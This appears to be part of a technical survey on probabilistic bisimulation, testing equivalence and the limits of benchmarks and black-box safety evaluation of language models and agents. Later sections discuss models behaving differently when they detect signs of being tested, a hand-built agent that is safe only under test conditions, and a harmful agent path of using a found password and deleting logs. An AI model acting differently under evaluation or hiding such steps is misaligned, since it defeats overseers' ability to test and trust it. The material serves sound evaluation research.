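The matching logic replaces $\langle a \rangle \varphi$ with $\langle a \rangle_q \varphi$, which means "the probability that an $a$-step leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds is greater than $q$". For example, $\langle \text{approve} \rangle_{0.7} \top$ is true of the 90/10 model and false of the 50/50 model. Larsen and Skou's logic also has "and", "or" and a formula for "no $a$-step is possible". Desharnais, Edalat and Panangaden later showed that $\top$, "and" and $\langle a \rangle_q$ are enough to separate any two states that are not probabilistically bisimilar.

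It may seem odd that this logic can do without "not", which plain modal logic needed to expose the faulty copy of P that sometimes freezes after opening a file. But if the faulty agent freezes 10% of the time, it has a lower probability of reaching a state where it can save. The formula

$$\langle \text{open} \rangle_{0.95} \langle \text{save} \rangle_0 \top$$

is therefore true of P and false of the faulty agent.

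### Tests with copies

Two agents, X and Y, each open a file and then try to save it. In X, every attempt to save succeeds with probability ½. In Y, a coin toss when the file is opened determines whether saving will always work or never work. Both agents save the file in half of all runs, so a tester who only watches complete runs sees the same frequencies.

If the tester copies the state after "open" and tries to save in both copies, both attempts succeed with probability ¼ for X and ½ for Y. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) uses an example with the same structure to show why tests need copies. A test in that paper can only stop with success, attempt a label and then continue with another test, or run two tests on separate copies. The probability of passing both tests is the product of the probabilities of passing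 each.

They proved that two states are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they pass each such test with the same probability. It follows from the definition that bisimilar states pass each test with the same probability. *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) gives an elementary proof of the converse for systems with finitely many states.

They sort the states into classes $C_1, \dots, C_k$, where two states share a class if they pass every test with the same probability. The task is to show that this sorting is a probabilistic bisimulation. Let $s$ and $t$ be in the same class, and let $x_i$ be the difference between their probabilities of reaching $C_i$ by an $a$-step. Take a test that states in $C_i$ pass with probability $c_i$. A tester can make the $a$-step and then run this test on $m$ copies, which all pass with probability $c_i^m$ if the step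 led to $C_i$. The overall probability is the same from $s$ and $t$, so

$$c_1^m x_1 + \dots + c_k^m x_k = 0 \quad \text{for } m = 1, 2, \dots, k.$$

If the numbers $c_i$ are positive and all different, the only solution is $x_1 = \dots = x_k = 0$, as required. Deng and Feng show how to build a test that gives each class either zero or its own positive value, with at least one class getting a positive value. They handle the classes that got zero by repeating the argument.

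A test without copies measures only the average chance of saving after "open", which is ½ for both X and Y. A test with two copies measures the average of the squared chance, which differs between X and Y.

### The minimal-probability assumption

A tester sees only successes and failures, not probabilities. *On the Discriminating Power of Testing Equivalences for Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (Bernardo, Sangiorgi and Vignudelli, 2014) reports Larsen and Skou's result that, for any two systems that are not probabilistically bisimilar, some test with copies can distinguish them with a probability as close to 1 as one wishes.

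The theorem assumes that every step probability in the system is a whole multiple of some fixed number $\varepsilon > 0$. Each possible next state then has probability at least $\varepsilon$, a label can lead from a given state to at most $1/\varepsilon$ next states, and two different step probabilities differ by at least $\varepsilon$. These bounds let a tester fix the number of copies in advance.

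Under this assumption, random choice can replace global testing. A hundred copies that could all save a file were not enough to tell agent W from agent U, because they might all have missed a branch. But if every branch has a probability of at least 0.1, the chance that all hundred copies miss a given branch is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. According to the published review of Larsen and Skou's paper, every property that Hennessy and Milner's logic can express is testable in this sense.

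Language models satisfy the assumption only if $\varepsilon$ is too small to be useful. If each word of a 100-word reply has a probability of ½, the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be even smaller. Van Breugel and colleagues proved their theorem without the assumption. It guarantees that some test succeeds with different probabilities on two systems that are not bisimilar, but the difference may be too small to measure.

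### Restarting and recording

Many testers cannot copy a system in mid-run. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, Stoelinga and Vaandrager assume the tester has only a reset button and a display that shows the current label. The tester runs the system many times and counts how often each trace occurs.

These systems can mix random choices with choices that follow no known probabilities. Fixing how the other choices are made gives each trace a definite probability, and this assignment of probabilities is called a trace distribution. In general a system has many trace distributions, but it has only one if all its choices are random and it always runs to its end.

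For example, suppose a provider sends each request to one of two models, in no fixed pattern. One model replies $b$ a third of the time and $c$ otherwise, and the other replies $b$ a quarter of the time and $d$ otherwise. The share of $b$'s need not settle down to any number, however long the tester continues. But for one model the number of $b$'s is about half the number of $c$'s, and for the other it is about a third of the number of $d$'s, so over many requests

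$$\#b \approx \tfrac12\, \#c + \tfrac13\, \#d.$$

A record that clearly violates this rule cannot plausibly come from such a provider.

Stoelinga and Vaandrager count a record as an observation of a system if its frequencies are close enough to those expected under some trace distributions of the system. At the usual 5% significance level, 42 heads in 100 tosses is an observation of a fair coin, but 38 heads is not. They proved that two systems with finitely many possible next steps from each state have the same observations exactly when they have the same trace distributions. *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager, 2007) gives the full proof, with a slightly weaker condition on the number of next steps.

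So a tester who can only restart and record will tell the 50/50 model from the 90/10 model, but not X from Y. Stoelinga and Vaandrager consider this tester more realistic for distributed systems, which testers can often copy only in their initial state. We don't yet know how much a tester without copies could gain from richer interaction. Bernardo and colleagues conjecture that test programs that combine random choices with unresolved ones are as powerful as copying, if we compare their highest and lowest chances of success.

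The method ignores the order of the runs. A record of 1,000 heads followed by 1,000 tails passes as the output of a fair coin, although a fair coin would almost never produce it. A provider who replaced one model with another halfway through an evaluation could produce a record like this.

For a chat model whose state is the visible transcript, traces are still enough to tell apart any two states that are not probabilistically bisimilar. The argument is nearly the same as for deterministic systems without probabilities. If every trace has the same probability from both states, so does each label $a$. When the probability of $a$ is not zero, dividing the probability of each trace that starts with $a$ by it shows that every trace also has the same probability from the two states reached after $a$. The original states are therefore probabilistically bisimilar, so copying a state can reduce the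 amount of testing needed but can't reveal any further differences.

### How many runs it takes

If a model gives a certain reply with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 299 runs, and for $p = 0.000001$ almost three million. If a reply has a probability of 0.01, a benchmark that runs each question once would miss it in 99 of 100 evaluations.

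Long paths take many more runs to detect. Suppose an agent does harm only if it finds a password, uses it and then deletes the log, and it takes each step with probability 0.1 once it has taken the one before. The whole path has a probability of 0.001, so the tester needs 2,995 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the tester can copy states, 39 attempts at each step are enough, for a total of at most 117 one-step attempts. At least one attempt at a given step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{39} \approx 0.984$, so all three steps succeed with probability $0.984^3 \approx 0.95$. A tester who moves on as soon as a step succeeds, and keeps the unused attempts for later steps, needs a total of only 61 attempts to succeed with probability of about 0.95.

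The gap widens quickly as the path gets longer. For five such steps, the tester needs either 299,572 full runs or a total of 89 one-step attempts shared across the steps.

The tester has to recognise progress toward the harmful outcome, because otherwise they have no basis for choosing which states to copy. Reaching the outcome from copied states shows only that it is possible. To estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, the tester has to multiply the success rates of all the steps.

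Comparing two rates can cost even more than finding a rare reply. By a standard approximation, to detect a difference between rates $p$ and $q$ four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$7.85 \cdot \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

runs of each model. This is 17 runs for approval rates of 50% and 90%, but about 39,000 for 50% and 51%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost, and no number of runs can prove that the difference is zero.

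### Distances and quantitative games

Probabilistic bisimilarity treats two systems as different even if their approval rates are 50% and 50.0001%, or if they differ only in some very unlikely step. Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2018) explain in *A van Benthem Theorem for Quantitative Probabilistic Modal Logic* that one would often like to call such systems almost the same, or to measure how different they are.

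Formulas with thresholds have this problem too, since $\langle \text{approve} \rangle_{0.5} \top$ is false at an approval rate of 50% and true at 50.0001%. In a quantitative logic, a formula instead has a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a value $v$ into $1 - v$, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and $\Diamond\varphi$ is the average value of $\varphi$ over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. A small change in the probabilities changes the value of $\Diamond\varphi$ only slightly.

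The game for this logic, from Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *A Modal Characterization Theorem for a Probabilistic Fuzzy Description Logic*, starts with two states and an allowance $\varepsilon$ for how much they may differ. It has only one kind of step. Each round goes as follows:

1. If the values of some atomic property at the two current states differ by more than $\varepsilon$, Spoiler wins.
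2. Duplicator pairs the next states of one system with those of the other. Each pair gets a probability, and these must add up to the correct probability for each next state.
3. Duplicator gives each pair its own allowance, with a weighted average of at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Spoiler picks any pair with positive probability, and the game continues from there with that pair's allowance.

The $n$-round game distance between two states is the smallest allowance (strictly, the infimum of the allowances) with which Duplicator can survive $n$ rounds. Unlike in the ordinary game, Duplicator moves first and must prepare for every choice Spoiler might make.

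For the payment models, let the next state record the reply, with "approved" as an atomic property. Duplicator pairs two approvals with probability 0.5, two rejections with probability 0.1, and a rejection by the 50/50 model with an approval by the 90/10 model with the remaining probability of 0.4. The matching pairs require no allowance and the mismatched pair requires 1, so the average allowance is 0.4. The formula $\Diamond\,\text{approved}$ has the values 0.5 and 0.9 in the two models, which also differ by 0.4.

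Wild and colleagues proved that this agreement always holds. The $n$-round game distance is the largest difference between the two states in the value of any formula of rank at most $n$, or the limit of such differences. Rank is modal depth except that an atomic property counts as 1, so $\Diamond\,\text{approved}$ has rank 2. If two systems have an $n$-round distance of 0.001, the value of a formula of rank at most $n$ differs by at most 0.001 between them.

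But small differences can add up. Suppose two models screen an endless series of payments, one approving 50% at random and the other 51%. On each payment, the chance that their replies differ is at least 0.01. After 100 payments the game distance is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and it approaches 1 as the series continues. This limit is reasonable, because a long enough record can be used to identify the model that produced it, but it means the unlimited distance can't show that two models are nearly alike.

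The discounted bisimulation metric gives later differences less weight. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced this kind of metric in 2004 for decision problems in which each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$. With a fixed way of choosing actions, the distance satisfies

$$d(s, t) = |R(s) - R(t)| + \gamma\, W_d(s, t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. The term $W_d(s, t)$ is the average distance between paired next states under the pairing that makes this average smallest. The equation defines $d$ in terms of itself, but because $\gamma$ is less than 1, it has exactly one bounded solution.

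Suppose the models with approval rates of 50% and 51% receive a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between two states that have both just approved a payment is 0.09, while the largest possible distance is 10. The metric also bounds the difference in the models' performance, measured as expected total reward discounted in the same way, by $d(s, t)$.

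### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani and colleagues, at the software company SAP, derived their consistency measure for language model agents from this metric. Such agents usually have no reward that one can read off at every step, and nobody can list the probabilities of all their next states. The measure, Recursive Semantic Divergence, therefore replaces the difference in rewards with a judgement of whether two actions agree, and the best pairing with an independent one:

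$$U(s, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(a, b)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s', t')\big].$$

Here the agent draws action $a$ in state $s$ and action $b$ in state $t$ independently, and $s'$ and $t'$ are the next states. The disagreement $\delta$ is scored as before, from 0 for equivalent actions to 1 for contradictory ones. The score of a state is $U(s, s)$, which compares the agent with itself.

Independent pairing changes what the number means. This table shows the disagreement over a single invoice for the payment models:

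| Models compared | Best pairing | Independent pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 with itself | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90/10 with itself | 0 | 0.18 |
| 50/50 with 90/10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the best pairing, the distance from any model to itself is 0, as a measure of equivalence requires. With independent pairing, the 50/50 model is as far from itself as from the 90/10 model. So Recursive Semantic Divergence measures how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a low score does not show that two agents are alike.

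A low $U(s, s)$ shows that an agent is predictable. Abichandani and colleagues prove that if $U(s, s)$ is below ¼, the agent chooses from one group of equivalent actions with a probability of at least $1 - 2U(s, s)$. If $U(s, s)$ is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%.

The measure also compares actions only at the same step in each run. If an agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, but books the flight first in another, both steps count as contradictions even though the runs have the same result.

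Abichandani and colleagues trained a network to predict the score. They collected 30 runs on each of 13 tasks from τ²-bench, where agents handle airline customer service, and 8 runs on each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, which covers jobs such as managing a calendar. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the actions agreed, and its verdict matched the researchers' on 96.7% of the 30 pairs they checked by hand.

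The network takes a numerical summary of the conversation so far as input. It is trained to predict the discounted disagreement over the next three steps plus its own estimate for the rest, with $\gamma = 0.8$. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen models, rewarding them for states with a low predicted score. The reward did not depend on whether the agent solved the task.

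In the results table, variation is the standard deviation of a progress score across eight runs of a task, divided by the mean score. Final progress is the share of the task completed.

| Benchmark | Model | Variation before → after | Final progress before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
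| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 → 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.45 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

The test sets were tiny, with eight tasks per benchmark for the Qwen-2.5 models. The comparison also leaves out every task on which at least one of the compared models made no progress, so it cannot show whether training made an agent fail completely and consistently.

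For the Qwen-2.5-7B models, Abichandani and colleagues also measured the divergence directly, by comparing the outputs of eight runs. On ToolSandbox, their training lowered it from 0.672 to 0.317, more than any other training method they tried. On τ²-bench, it barely changed, from 0.873 to 0.875, although the training was meant to reduce it. On one τ²-bench task, the model failed more often after this training, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of successful runs worked better on τ²-bench, lowering the divergence to 0.800 and raising final progress to 0.46.

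## How real benchmarks differ from arbitrary formulas

An evaluator can infer $n$-round equivalence from identical results on a test battery only if premise 4 holds, meaning that the battery separates every pair of systems that some formula of depth $n$ separates. Benchmark writers have other aims. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand items, mostly single questions, and let a program or another model grade the replies, often in conditions quite unlike ordinary use.

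### What a list of items leaves out

The formulas of depth at most $n$ are closed under "not" and "and", meaning that if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are among them, so are $\neg\varphi$ and $\varphi \wedge \psi$. A benchmark is a finite list without this property. A tester loses no information when the missing "and" is at the outermost level, because the verdicts on $\varphi$ and $\psi$ determine whether $\varphi \wedge \psi$ is true. The tester can lose information when the "and" is inside a step operator, as with agents P and Q, because the formula that separates them needs its "and" after the first step.

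Even this loss disappears for deterministic systems, such as a chat model whose state is the visible transcript, because traces of up to $n$ steps determine whether two systems are $n$-round equivalent. The battery may still omit the traces that would distinguish them.

An average leaves out even more information, since two models that both score 90% on 100 items can get different verdicts on as many as 20 of them. Even if the models get the same verdict on each of the 100 items, it doesn't follow that they would on any other item.

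### Boards that differ only after several moves

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that short items can be very misleading. They studied tasks in which a deterministic finite automaton (a deterministic transition system with finitely many states) fixes the valid sequences, as the rules of a game or the streets of a city do. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that, for any two states in the smallest automaton for a task, some sequence of labels is valid from one and invalid from the other, but that sequence may be long.

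One of their examples is a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is valid if the column has room. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a "model" that ignores the board and picks a column at random would get almost full marks on a benchmark that asks for one valid move. Each column can hold 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7 \approx 99.3\%$ of all states, and in those states every move is valid.

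A perfect score on depth-1 tests would be much stronger evidence than a nearly perfect one. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the valid next moves after every valid sequence also allows exactly the valid sequences of every length. Depth-1 tests are therefore enough if the tester runs them after every possible history, but a nearly perfect score does not mean that the model has nearly learned the rules.

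For two states $q_1$ and $q_2$, Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode boundary as the set of sequences that are valid from both states until the last step, which is valid only from $q_1$. The Myhill-Nerode interior contains the sequences valid from both. Spoiler has to play a boundary sequence to win, and Duplicator survives as long as the play stays in the interior.

Suppose column 1 has room for three more disks on one board and four on the other, and each of the other six columns has the same amount of room on both boards, at least four places. The boards are 3-round equivalent. Of the $7^4 = 2{,}401$ sequences of four moves, only "1, 1, 1, 1" separates them.

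For a pair of boards in the paper, the shortest boundary sequence also has four moves, and the longest has 30. Vafa and colleagues report that about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not separate these boards. This must be a mistake, because seven columns allow only $7^{29} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24}$ sequences of that length. Their argument does not depend on the exact number, however.

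### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned the idea into two tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, since the same continuations are valid after both. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary, made up of sequences that separate the states under the model, with the true one. Precision is the share of the model's separating sequences that really separate the states, and recall is the share of the true separating sequences that also separate them under the model. The random Connect-4 player has a recall of 0. Since a language model gives every continuation some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a step as possible only if its probability is above 0.01.

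They applied the tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on taxi routes in Manhattan, whose street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and one from random routes. All three produced valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

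| Training routes | Next-token test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-token test checks whether the model's most likely next direction is legal. The location probe is a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from the model's internal numbers. Earlier researchers had used both tests, and all three models look excellent on them.

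The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after the first route and checked every direction in them after the second. A single direction below the threshold failed the pair. Checking full continuations instead of only the next direction lowered the score of the model trained on random routes from 100% to 50%.

Detours showed that the failures matter in practice. At each step, there was a 1% chance that Vafa and colleagues would replace the model's chosen direction with a random legal one. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes and from 96% to 52% for the one trained with varied traffic. The shortest training routes average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of the first model's routes would have included a detour, and nearly all of those must have failed. With a detour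 probability of 10%, both models produced valid routes less than 10% of the time. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time with a detour probability of 75%.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether these models had learned the right map and only made occasional mistakes. They reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they instead reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate, it was much closer to the real one.

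The same contrast appears in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on random legal games scored 0.98, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

### Logic puzzles for chat models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either.

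GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters solved 98% of the puzzles and had the best compression score, 0.53. No model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall.

These scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem. A model failed a pair if it judged any of five sampled statements differently after the two histories. If a model judged each statement wrongly 16% of the time, independently at random, it would give matching judgements on all five with a probability of

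$$(1 - 2 \cdot 0.16 \cdot 0.84)^5 \approx 0.21,$$

which is GPT-4's score. The test shows that GPT-4's judgements were unreliable, but it does not separate random errors from a consistently wrong picture of the seats. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current chat models.

### Newer world-model experiments

Later researchers repeated the taxi experiment with small models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the random routes. All its models scored 100% on the next-token test, and the best compression score was 0.71, from a model also trained to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the shortest routes. Training a model to predict several tokens at once improved compression but slightly lowered distinction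 precision. This trade can easily arise because treating more histories alike helps with pairs that lead to the same state but hurts with pairs that lead to different states.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) casts doubt on whether failing a compression test means that a model hasn't represented the intersection two routes share. It examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. For all 146 pairs, the correct shared intersection could be decoded from the model's internal numbers after each route. The model apparently loses track of its location later, on the way to the destination. With more distant destinations, compression fell as illegal moves became more common, with a correlation of −0.957 across seven ranges of distance. One fix raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and the success rate on trips with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

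A failed pair shows that the model behaves differently after the two routes, which is what the games test, but not that the model lacks a representation of the current state. The difference in behaviour can also be small. A direction with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure because the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by asking a simpler question about chess. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To find counterexamples, an opponent program plays White and picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

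None of the 24 small chess models tested was sound. One, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White followed the model's own preferences, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% against the opponent program. Testing it only against itself would have greatly understated how often it fails against other opponents.

### The resolution of the grader

Premise 3 can also fail because of the grader that judges the reply. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a grader by dividing the texts it reads into cells, where two texts share a cell if the grader cannot tell them apart. Anything the grader computes, including its verdict, is the same for every text in a cell.

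Mahran's example is a set of worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes 20 kinds of solution. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer sorts these into ten cells, one for each answer, so it cannot reward valid reasoning, however long the rubric is.

In the bisimulation game, a coarse grader merges labels. Suppose a grader records that an agent opened a file and then finished, but not whether it saved or discarded. P and Q can then both do only "open" followed by "finish". This makes them bisimilar, so no formula of any depth over the merged labels separates them, and longer items would not help.

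Merging labels can also reintroduce the hidden branching of the cat-or-dog example. Even if the chat model names the animal in its reply, a grader that records only "ready" gives both replies the same label, and that label then leads to two different states.

Mahran defines an echo test to work out what a pass can establish. The grader sends a text, and the system passes if the grader cannot tell the reply from the original text. If the system confuses two texts that the grader can tell apart, it gives the same reply to both and fails on at least one. A system that passes on every possible text must therefore draw every distinction that the grader draws. It may draw many more, but the grader has no way to find out.

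The argument assumes that the current text alone determines each reply. If replies involve chance, a system can pass on both of two texts it confuses, with probability at most ¼. With $m$ repetitions of each text, the bound falls to $4^{-m}$. A system can also tell texts apart without being competent, since one that copies its input passes every echo test.

Real judges differ in resolution. Mahran cites one study in which a benchmark score changed when researchers replaced the judge but kept the same replies, and another in which judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A second judge helps only if it separates some pair of texts that the first does not. A judge that checks only whether the reasoning is valid sorts solutions into two cells, but together with the judge of final answers it separates all 20 kinds of solution. Ten copies of the final-answer judge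 still have only ten cells between them, although averaging several verdicts can reduce a judge's random errors, which Mahran's exact partitions leave out.

### Equivalence relative to an evaluator

An earlier proposal makes the evaluator part of the definition. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a sequence is random enough if observers with limited resources cannot tell it from coin tosses. They model a capability as a source of acceptable replies. An evaluator exchanges queries and replies with a black box, which is either the model or the true source, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator $\varepsilon$-distinguishes the two if

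$$\big|\Pr[\text{accepts the model}] - \Pr[\text{accepts the true source}]\big| > \varepsilon.$$

While $n$-round equivalence covers every formula of a given depth, this definition covers only the evaluators one has, so the result depends heavily on which evaluators those are. Suppose a model gets 99% of a benchmark right and the true source gets everything right. If an evaluator asks one random question and accepts a correct answer, the difference between their acceptance probabilities is 0.01. If an evaluator asks 100 random questions and rejects after any mistake, the difference is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. In the Connect-4 example, an evaluator who asks for a move only when six columns are full would catch the random player six times out of seven.

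Murty and colleagues regard a fixed dataset as a weak evaluator because a model can get the labels right by learning shortcuts. They argue that a claim about a capability should name the evaluator, and that developers who spend more on models should also spend more on evaluation. They leave open how many examples an evaluator needs compared with the model.

### Contexts that are rare in testing

A depth-1 formula may separate two systems but be missing from a battery because its prompt rarely comes up in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

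Suppose a context makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test items and at least a share $\delta$ of real use. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one outside this context, but inside it the two models' average losses differ by $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws $m$ items independently from the test distribution and estimates the risk in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

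$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1 - \varepsilon)^m.$$

With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no item falls in the rare context. The tester then sees the same replies from both models and must give both the same estimate. But the true risks are at least $\delta L$ apart, so the estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one model, and by at least $\delta L/4$ on average over the two.

For example, suppose the context makes up 0.1% of test items and 20% of real use, and the unsafe model always fails there. With 500 items, the chance of missing the context is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, so a model that fails in a fifth of real use would have a perfect record in 61% of such evaluations. The bound on the expected error is $0.05 \times 0.61 \approx 0.03$.

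Srivastava proves a weaker bound, $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$, for a tester who chooses each item after seeing earlier replies. It covers a worst case in which the dangerous inputs are scattered so that earlier replies don't help the tester find them. These inputs are then, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so the bound is only about 0.0002 for 100 items in the example.

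Both results concern worst-case models, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces them. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, so the bounds matter for contexts that nobody thought of.

### Signs of being tested

Premise 1 requires a fixed system, and predicting behaviour in real use also requires assuming that the tested and deployed systems are the same. This assumption can fail without any change to a model's weights if the model's behaviour depends on signs of being tested, such as the format of a prompt. If we count the sign as part of the prompt, the system is fixed again, but premise 4 fails because every item in the battery contains the sign.

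Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a non-identifiability theorem for this situation. Here a hypothesis is a complete account of how a system behaves in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on information related to the test.
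3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the interactions that the evaluator can see and disagree elsewhere.

No test of this kind can then determine which of the two hypotheses is true, because both assign the same probability to every possible test record. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and whether that assumption holds for a particular trained model is an empirical question.

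A small simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent has to cross a grid with fatal lava tiles. The bridge across the lava always has visible guardrails in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, and the other takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 episodes each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of deployments, while the second failed in 0.008% of tests and 48.381% of deployments. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents by hand, so the simulation shows that such a gap is possible but not how often it occurs. An agent that merely needs guardrails to find its way could also pass the tests and fail later, and testers could not tell from the test results which kind of agent they had.

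A second result gives a limit on how far behaviour can shift. Let $R$ be the situation, either testing or deployment with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything the system can observe. The mutual information $I(Z; R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. For any set of actions, the probabilities in testing and deployment then differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)},$$

with the information measured in natural units. Suppose the only sign is a yes-or-no feature from which one could guess the situation correctly 55% of the time. The information is then about 0.005, and behaviour can differ by at most 0.10. If the signs give the situation away completely, the formula yields 1.18, which is no limit at all.

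### Repairing the premises

Longer items help with premise 4 because they let a battery detect differences that appear only after several steps. The number of possible sequences grows with every step, but a moderate length can be enough. Vafa and colleagues used sequences of five steps to search for the true boundary between two taxi states, and got similar results with longer ones.

Paired prefixes also address premise 4 by directing the tester to places where mistakes are likely. The tester takes two histories that should lead to the same state and looks for a continuation that the model treats differently after one than after the other. This is the bisimulation game between two transcripts of one model. The tester does not need to know which continuations are correct, only that the histories are equivalent. For a street map, a board game or a system of file permissions, the rules determine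 whether they are. In an open conversation, people may disagree.

Keeping test items secret guards against memorisation. Murty and colleagues note that benchmarks leak into training data, and a model that has memorised the published items may fail on similar ones. If the tester also draws the secret items at random from a wide range, a statistical claim can replace premise 4. A system that passes 300 such items has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1% on that range. The system could still fail every time in a context that makes up 0.1% of the range. Secret items can also look like test items, so they help with premise 1 only if they resemble real use closely enough to lower $I(Z; R)$.

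Sharper graders repair premise 3. For example, a grader that inspects the database after an agent has finished can separate outcomes that look identical in the agent's final message. But better grading adds no prompts, so it cannot make up for having few items.

Access to a model's internals can help with premise 1. If a test prompt and an ordinary prompt put a model into exactly the same internal state, its next reply has the same probabilities after both. Different prompts rarely do this, so testers use probes that read only part of the state. As Mahran points out, different probe readings prove that two states differ, but a probe can also give the same reading for two different states.

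Srivastava derives a sample size for testers whose probe detects the rare context. If the probe is right 90% of the time both inside and outside the context, the formula requires about 61,700 samples from real use and as many from testing to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how rare the context is in testing. That cannot be right, because the tester has to estimate losses inside the context from test samples, and almost none of those come from it. A tester who could observe losses in real use would not need the probe, because the inequality Srivastava uses gives the same accuracy for a plain average of 738 samples.

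Probes can also pick up information that a model does not use. Balogh and Jelasity could decode board positions from their chess models, but in most of the models the decoded positions did not causally affect the choice of the next move. A tester who found the correct board inside such a model would learn little about whether its next move would be legal.
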